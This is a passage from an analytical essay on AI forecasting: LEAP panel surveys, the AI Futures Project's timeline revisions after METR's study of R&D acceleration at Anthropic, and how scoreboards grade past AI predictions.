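| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average expert's change was equivalent in size to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, which raises a forecaster's expected level by 0.20. Averaging the levels means treating the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans, which is debatable.

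The shift in the same results looks larger when measured by first choices, meaning the level each person gave the most probability. The share of experts whose first choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common first choice changed from "decade" to "century". But a small revision can change a first choice. Someone who moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to the reverse has a new first choice, although their expected level has risen by only 0.02.

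The experts' average rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9. At least 200 of the 264 participants must have been experts, since the panel started with only 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the experts' average change is therefore about 0.06, roughly a third of the rise.

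But many of the individual changes may well be noise. Few people remember a distribution they entered nine months earlier, so most will enter a slightly different one even if their view hasn't changed. The institute could measure this by asking a random subset of the panel the same question twice within two weeks. Without this check, we can't tell how many of the 26% who moved by more than a point had changed their minds.

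Judging whether the panel moved enough is harder. The Augenblick–Rabin rule from the theory of updating gives a rough yardstick. In summer 2025, the average expert gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8. A rational forecaster who starts there should expect the squares of their later changes to add up to 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23, by the time the answer is known. If the uncertainty shrinks evenly over the 15 years to 2040, nine months account for a twentieth of that total, or about 0.012. The square root is about 0.11, so a typical move over nine months would be about 11 percentage points.

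By spring 2026 the experts' figure was 70%, a move of 7 points. That is somewhat less than typical, but an average of many forecasts should move less than one person's forecast, because some individual changes cancel out. Each percentage also covers everyone who answered that wave, including people who answered only one. The small move is therefore no evidence that the experts were ignoring the news. It would be more worrying if they had learned a lot about AI's effects by 2040, but people disagree about how much there was to learn. For example, a better coding model is weaker evidence about whether AI will matter as much as electricity than it is about coding models, where the evidence is strong.

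The superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, and ended up almost exactly matching the experts' estimates from the previous summer. Perhaps the experts saw what was coming earlier, or perhaps the superforecasters copied them after the first results came out. If a third round of the same question showed the superforecasters again matching the experts' previous estimates, they could improve their forecasts by adopting the experts' current ones.

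### When the panel expects AGI

In Wave 8, the institute also asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely year if they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. If we treat the median answers as one forecaster's, we can multiply the two parts to get an overall forecast.

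| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's headline. The 2057 date is the right one to compare with forecasts that allow for AGI never arriving, such as the AI Futures Project's, which gives much earlier dates.

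The institute's summary also gives two definitions of AGI. The main text has the one described earlier, which requires a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and limits its cost. A footnote instead describes a commercial system that exceeds the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires more skill, but it sets no cost limit and would let a system qualify even if it failed completely in a few occupations. A very expensive system that outperformed the world's best lawyers, analysts and programmers could meet the footnote's definition decades before it met the main text's cost limit. The date of 2050 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the panelists saw.

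Good Judgment raised a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, arguing that LEAP's summary of Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI forecasting than the full report did. The company has a commercial interest in that question, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

The AGI question also depends on a vote by the panel, but it is better designed than the scenario question because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so their answers are probabilities. However, the panel is due to end in 2028, and even the 25th percentile of the experts' distribution is 2039. Unless the institute extends the panel or appoints a successor, nobody will be able to resolve the question by its own rule.

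### Short-range forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's questions with nearer deadlines are a better test of the panel's accuracy, and several of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In Wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that the forecasts experts and superforecasters made in its 2022 tournament were too low on three other benchmarks.

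The forecast did miss, but the test is coarse because the section had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. According to a note below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. A forecaster who looked only at the top score of 7% would have missed that models could already solve a fifth of the problems. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

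Events also nearly made a Wave 9 forecast obsolete. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Both models had already been released, so the institute ruled that the order didn't count. Many people would call it the kind of event the question was about, and slightly different wording would have made the median forecast look far too late.

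The best test so far comes from Wave 8, in which panelists forecast what the record for METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026 and in what year it would reach eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The third column of the table shows how often the record would have to double to reach each group's forecast by 31 December.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for eight hours |
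|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched METR's original estimate, a doubling every seven months. METR had already published a faster estimate in January, a doubling every 131 days since 2023, which would have taken the record to almost six hours by the end of the year. A slowdown was plausible. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January estimate, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power, but the panelists' medians could be right only if the slowdown started immediately.

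On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The record had doubled while panelists were still answering. It had passed the public's median forecast and was within 24 minutes of the superforecasters', with nearly eight months of the year left. The wave's medians therefore mix forecasts made before and after the news. The institute could compare early answers with late ones, although people who answer late may differ in other ways.

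The forecasts for eight hours look even more cautious. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, a record of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 would reach eight hours in about February 2027. The experts' median forecast was 2030, which makes sense only if growth slows sharply or METR becomes unable to measure it.

Measurement was a serious concern. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so few could confirm an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. In an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, the average respondent gave only about a 60% chance that a question on the time horizon at the end of 2026 would resolve clearly. A panelist who thought the series of measurements might end could reasonably have given a late date without expecting AI progress to slow.

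METR changed the tasks in its November update, adding some that take people far longer than those in the original set, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues gave for the best public models is a 50% horizon, which can't be converted reliably into an 80% one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was about eleven times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, which is less than METR had already measured in May. If the 80% horizon has instead doubled every 3.6 months since May, the rate the new study estimates for the 50% horizon, it should now be nearly twelve hours.

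The forecasts are for the longest horizon achieved during 2026, so the Mythos result would still count even if the new tasks produced a lower figure. Developers have released considerably stronger models since May, and the panel's medians are probably too low. The size of the error depends on whether the institute treats METR's new tasks as a continuation of the old series.

None of this shows that the panel underestimated AI at ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test sets favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers. Naam calculates that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of its internal tasks lasting two to four hours, so the tasks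 they could complete 80% of the time would be shorter than that. A panelist who doubted that AI could reliably do half a day's work in a real company would have been right about OpenAI in October, but would still have lost points when scored against METR's benchmark.

Cotra, who works at METR, decided within weeks that her January forecasts of AI's software skills were too low. The summaries of LEAP's Waves 9 and 10 report no repeated questions, so its members have had no comparable chance to revise their forecasts. Asking the same people the eight-hour question again would show how much each of them changed their estimate after the Mythos result, and METR's measurements could show within a year or two whether they had changed it enough.

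## How does one team keep its AI forecast up to date?

The AI Futures Project has published dates for advanced AI five times in nineteen months. The first set came out in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The team revised them in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the team and has written the revisions with Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and others.

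The team tracks several milestones. At the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would match or beat leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The original forecast used a slightly stronger version of AC, called a "superhuman coder".

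The table gives the authors' own median dates, which can differ from what their model produces.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April | before 2030 |
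| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | 2029 or later | 2029 or later |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Within a year, Lifland pushed his date for the coding milestone about two years later and then reversed the change. The November dates are for SAR, which the team expects to come after AC, so the matching AC dates would be earlier.

### From a story to a simulation

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), the host says that the story forks partway through and that the appendices contain numerical forecasts. The authors never thought that events would match the story in detail. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular kind of goals they have in the story.

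Events in the story also happened sooner than most of the authors' median forecasts. Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he put his own median in 2030 to allow for problems he hadn't thought of.

The team replaced that model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation whose main input is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation counts as doubling effective compute. The simulation uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then calculates when a leading company will have that much.

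The forecast depends on how fast companies can add chips and staff, and on how much AI speeds up the research. Once there is an Automated Coder (AC), the simulation tracks its "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. An AC becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when it has top-level taste. The team runs the simulation repeatedly with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of dates.

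The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the delay came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, which predicts less speedup before coding is fully automated. The team said these improvements changed its views more than the new evidence did.

Both lead authors then decided how far to trust the model's result. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He adjusted this to mid-2032, partly because training data might run short. (The team's next post gives his December median as early 2032.) His 80% range was mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo still felt that AC could not be more than five years away, but he mostly followed the model and moved his dates later.

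The simpler version of the model, by Thomas Kwa at METR, has only eight parameters and gives a date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research and development, according to METR's *Notes*. This helps check whether the date depends on the full model's complexity, though the two models share the same basic approach.

### Faster progress in early 2026

Three months later the dates moved earlier, this time mostly because of evidence. METR had changed its task set and tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

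Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, this moves his forecast about six months earlier. This change is a judgment about what the milestone requires, so METR's data alone can't show whether it was right.

The AI Futures Project also considered evidence from outside its model. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some company researchers the team respected kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner than the team expected. The team gave their view some weight, reasoning that AC by 2029 would look less likely if nobody inside the companies expected it. The team members' median forecasts for TED-AI moved to dates about a year and a half earlier.

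### The August shortcut

By August the AI Futures Project had become unhappy with using the time horizon as its only guide to the Automated Coder (AC), because nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The team added two other ways to estimate how capable an AC must be. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each author chose weights for the three methods, and uplift got the most weight.

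The uplift method has a simple version that anyone can work through. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the team tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. The wait is

doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes about 15 months and AC comes in late 2027.

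The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time, counting from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | spring 2030 |

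The target matters least, since raising it from 20x to the full model's median of 32x adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more and is hard to measure. The 1.04x figure is the low end of a METR experiment, which METR thought was biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound. The 4x figure is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026.

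Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal 4x would mean Anthropic's AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings, without any AI. The post calls this very unlikely. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. But 2x is not an extreme guess. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argued in METR's notes that this implies an uplift above 2x under standard economic assumptions.

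The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Some of that growth reflects one model, Mythos, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought progress was slower.

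The team argued that exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown. This is true if employees always overstate the excess by the same factor. If the true excess were half of what they reported, it would still have risen twelvefold, from 0.125 to 1.5. But people may well exaggerate more as they become enthusiastic about a tool, and then the true doubling time would be longer.

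The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods describe the same few companies and the same models. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

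### Turning a grade into a date

The team also checks its forecasts by comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. For each measure, such as benchmark scores or company revenue, it asks how quickly reality has moved compared with the story. If AI needed 16 months to make the progress that it makes in 12 months of the story, the pace would be 75%. The team then assumes that the same pace will continue:

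time until the milestone = time in the story / pace.

In April the overall pace was about 65% of the story's, which pointed to AC in 2028. In August the team put it at 70–90%. A pace of 75% gave mid-2027 and one of 60% gave early 2028. Those dates imply that the story reaches AC about 20 months after publication, around the end of 2026. On that basis, a pace of 70% would bring AC in roughly September 2027, and 90% in roughly February 2027. Kokotajlo used this method to move his AC forecast just one month earlier than the model's.

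The measures behind the overall pace vary widely. In the team's earlier grading, uplift was at 17% of what the story predicted by then, while the revenue of leading AI companies was at 80%. Uplift scored low partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, when the story begins. The August grading also dropped some predictions about 2025 and left out DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that a rise from 65% to 75% reflects changes in the grading as well as in the world.

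The team grades the plot separately. It judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a top priority. As far as the team could tell, this hadn't happened. The story also put Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's best, which the team considered basically right. The story's least accurate numerical prediction was how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

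### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November, three months after the August revision, METR published the evidence that changed the forecast most, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 key employees.

The blogger Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main evidence in the public version comes from Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

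Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speedup of 1.7x, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Outside forecasters could not have seen those models' scores in August.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* lists other possible causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. METR thought these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits the view that AI use was the main cause, since the scores began to rise faster when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for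 hours.

Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Their reliability matters because entering 12x into the August shortcut would put the excess at 11 already, less than one doubling from 19, and AC about four months away.

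Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it model access and computing credits. METR also contradicted Anthropic's public risk report from August, concluding that it understated the acceleration.

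The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised the public part of the evidence. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this jump, Ord found a speedup of only about 1.4x. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were the only evidence Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

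METR raised two further doubts about the comparison. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since its speedup looks smaller against other companies' models than against its own past. METR also tried different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and still found roughly a doubling in almost every version.

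### How the team reached 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2x and 2.4x at the ends of METR's plausible range.

Speeding up progress 1.7x requires much more than a 1.7x uplift in staff productivity. Suppose half of progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up, and half from better software. For total progress to go 1.7 times as fast, software progress would have to go 2.4 times as fast. Researchers would need an even larger productivity boost if they had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

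In the *AI 2027* story, the speedup reaches this level about five months later. On this measure, actual progress had moved ahead of a scenario that the team had judged too fast only three months earlier. This is partly because the August grade relied on the information available then.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
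| Extend the growth of self-reported staff uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulation runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

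The last method reused the existing simulation, in which each run takes one set of inputs and produces one possible history, including how much AI speeds up progress each month. The team did not change the input distributions and kept only the runs that matched its reading of METR's estimate. Before the study, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November, or fewer than 40 runs in 1,000.

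The surviving runs are also unusual because, in the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is a large part of why the median date is so early. The filter doesn't show whether AI really has that level of taste or whether the simulation just can't produce a 1.7x speedup without it.

Adding a second condition, that the speedup was 1.2x in May, makes the forecast later even though the November speedup stays the same. Suppose two runs both reach 1.7x in November, one starting from 1.2x in May and the other from 1.05x. The excess over 1x grew 3.5-fold in the first run and 14-fold in the second. If both continue to grow in the same way, the second will soon be far ahead, but the May condition excludes that run.

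All six authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo's median for SAR had been about the end of 2028, so his estimate moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

### What a 4% surprise says about the model

The surprise at 4% matters because it concerned the feedback from AI to AI research, the process the model was built to describe. If the model had made 25 unrelated forecasts, about one of them should miss by that much, so a single miss wouldn't mean much. The December 2025 revision had moved the coding dates later largely by reducing the speedup expected before full automation. METR's finding suggests that this change went in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo's intuition had been better than the model he deferred to.

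A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much confidence the model should lose. Suppose someone thought the odds were 4 to 1 that it was roughly right. Suppose the alternative was a rival model that gave a 40% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7x. If the speedup had certainly happened, the odds would fall to

4 × 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.4,

which is a 29% chance that the team's model was roughly right.

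METR's estimate is uncertain, though. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting something like this if the true speedup were at least 1.7x, and a 20% chance if it were lower. The probability of the report would then be 22% under the team's model and 44% under the rival. The odds in favor of the team's model would fall only to 2 to 1, and the probability that the true speedup was at least 1.7x would be about one in three.

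By contrast, the filtered simulation treats the 1.7x speedup as certain. It also keeps using a model that gave the result less than a 4% chance. A more cautious method would run the filter for speedups from 1.2x to 2.4x, weight the results by how plausible each speedup is, and include a rival model. The team gave several estimates that don't need the full simulation, and most of them also fall in 2027. But nearly all depend on the same recent acceleration at Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

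### Can the dates be compared?

A chart of the team's headline dates would compare different things. The milestone changed from a superhuman coder to AC, and the November headline was about SAR. The assumptions behind the dates also changed. Until August, the team hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some authors assumed they didn't. Since then, the team has assumed for all its dates that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

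This condition can change a forecaster's median even when their opinion stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% = 42%. The same person could give a median in 2027 with the team's condition and a later one without it.

The team has done more than most forecasters to deal with this. In January 2026 it published a post to clear up misunderstandings about how its dates had moved. Dated versions of the authors' forecasts remain on its website, and the AI Futures Project has plotted the authors' AGI dates since 2021 using TED-AI as the definition throughout. That chart is the best guide to the direction of their views, but it can't separate changes in belief from changes in the unstated assumption about slowdowns before August.

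### How fast does the trend speed up?

Critics of the original model, including the blogger titotal, objected that its results depended on assuming that the time horizon would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The team still expects this because it thinks AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite. If growth were only exponential, with doublings at a steady rate, the horizon would never become infinite. This is a good reason to expect the doublings to speed up at some point, but it doesn't show when that will start or how sharp the change will be.

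The effect on the date is large. Take the 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours in April 2026 and Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must double 10.4 times. If the next doubling takes four months, the date depends on how much shorter each later one is:

| Each doubling takes | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| the same time as the last | 42 months | September 2029 |
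| 5% less time | 33 months | January 2029 |
| 10% less time | 27 months | June 2028 |
| 15% less time | 22 months | January 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, which matches the 10% row. This may be a coincidence, since the full model includes other effects. But in the table, changing an assumption that nobody can measure well moves the forecast by more than a year.

The 10% assumption also means that the date depends little on how good an Automated Coder must be. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on), so the total can never exceed 40 months. Tripling the requirement to three years adds only two months, compared with six under steady doubling.

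METR's estimates offer some support for a bend in the curve, since the doubling time fell from a long-run figure of about seven months to 3.6 months in November 2026. But the tasks changed in between, and a one-time speedup can produce the same figures without continuing acceleration. To address this uncertainty, the team added the uplift and revenue methods in August, because the exact shape of the curve matters much less for uplift. The forecast now depends less on one assumption, although the doubling time of uplift, taken partly from staff surveys, has a similar influence.

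### Benchmarks and real research

Naam's objection that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks also applies to this team's forecasts. He argues that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks by next year that would take people years, while data from Google and OpenAI show it completing far shorter ones. He says the *AI 2027* scenario is one of the forecasts that overestimated the length of the research tasks AI can do.

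METR's study measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind that Naam considers misleading, so it doesn't refute this. METR acknowledged that the index might overstate real improvement, but it could also understate it. Rodriguez notes that METR found little acceleration in AI's scores on mathematics tests, even though AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

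Short horizons on real work are compatible with a 1.7x speedup today, because AI can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone. For example, it can test ten ideas that a researcher had no time to try. Short horizons are stronger evidence against an SAR as early as 2027, because a company can't replace all its researchers with systems that need help every few hours.

According to Anthropic, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Extending that trend gives the team's estimate of late 2027, but the remaining tasks are probably harder than the ones AI took over first.

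Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has published less detail about its internal work than OpenAI has. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so the disagreement may partly reflect a difference between the companies. Anthropic could test this by publishing its models' success rates on real research tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI does. In his statement, McCandlish promised that the company would provide its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks.

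## How are past AI predictions graded, and who came closest?

Whether AI forecasters look too bold or too cautious depends largely on which predictions a grader collects. Public lists of famous claims mostly contain predictions that AI would advance faster than it did. When researchers grade a defined group on a fixed set of questions, they usually find that the group underestimated AI progress, at least in capabilities.

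To grade predictions fairly, the grader has to record them and set the rules for judging them before anyone knows the outcome. The grader should also state why each prediction was included, so that nobody can pick out the failures afterwards. If the forecaster gave a probability, the grader should keep it, because someone who gave an event a 30% chance was not simply wrong when it happened. Even then, a hit rate depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow would not be impressive, and concludes that graders can only compare forecasters with one another.

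### Two public scoreboards

The AI Forecast Ledger had logged 12 well-known claims by 15 August 2026 and settled five. The only one that proved correct was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's claim about radiologists, Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

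The Ledger's design is fairly careful. Each entry has a written rule for what counts as a hit, links to dated evidence with archived copies, and a history of changes to the verdict. Two AI models also check the verdicts blind. But the rule doesn't always match the claim. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger counts this as a hit only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of US radiologists instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but a grader who compared how well AI and radiologists read scans might reach a different verdict on his claim about deep learning. The headline evidence for this miss in the Ledger's September issue is a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023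 and 2055. That forecast is unresolved and can't show what had happened by 2021.

The hit also needs careful interpretation because it comes from a bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Paul Christiano that an AI would win the medal, but people can sensibly bet on something they think unlikely if the odds are long enough. The verdict therefore doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected the AI to win.

The Ledger says it includes claims because they were among the "loudest". Loudness is hard to measure, and some predictions are still famous because they failed. The Hinton entry's history begins in June 2026, after the deadlines of all five settled claims, which fell in 2021 or 2025. If the editors added the others at about the same time, they could have looked up every answer before choosing.

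The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) labels predictions either "closed", meaning falsified, or "open", and has no category for those that came true. A forecaster who got 90 of 100 predictions right and one who got all ten wrong would each have ten closed entries, so the list can't measure anyone's accuracy.

Many of the Archive's entries are clear failures. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Others are harder to call false. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. If Good meant 55%, the miss gives a Brier score of 0.605, which is worse than the 0.5 for someone who said 50%. Masayoshi Son's entry combines a claim about the next year with one about the next 30 years, and the Archive closed both when the first failed. Mark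 Zuckerberg's entry describes a goal. Andrew Ng's gives the timing as "in the near future", and the editors supplied a deadline of 2021.

### Why the bold claims settle first

Until AI reaches a milestone, the only predictions that it will arrive by a given date that can be settled are those that were too early. Suppose five people predict that AI will reach a milestone by 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2034, and it arrives in 2030. Their median is exactly right, but at the end of 2029 a scoreboard would show two settled predictions, both missed, and readers would conclude that people expect too much of AI. A year later, the other three would all be hits.

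The Ledger's open claims include some of its more cautious ones, such as Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI was a decade away and Demis Hassabis's that AGI would take five to ten years. The next claim due, "Agents earn revenue", had a 2026 target and is the one missing from the September issue. Even if the five settled claims were a random sample, one hit in five would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

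Claims that AI will *not* do something by a certain date, by contrast, fail as soon as AI does it and can't succeed until the deadline. A scoreboard that collected as many of these as bold claims that AI will do something would give a more balanced picture of a fast-moving field.

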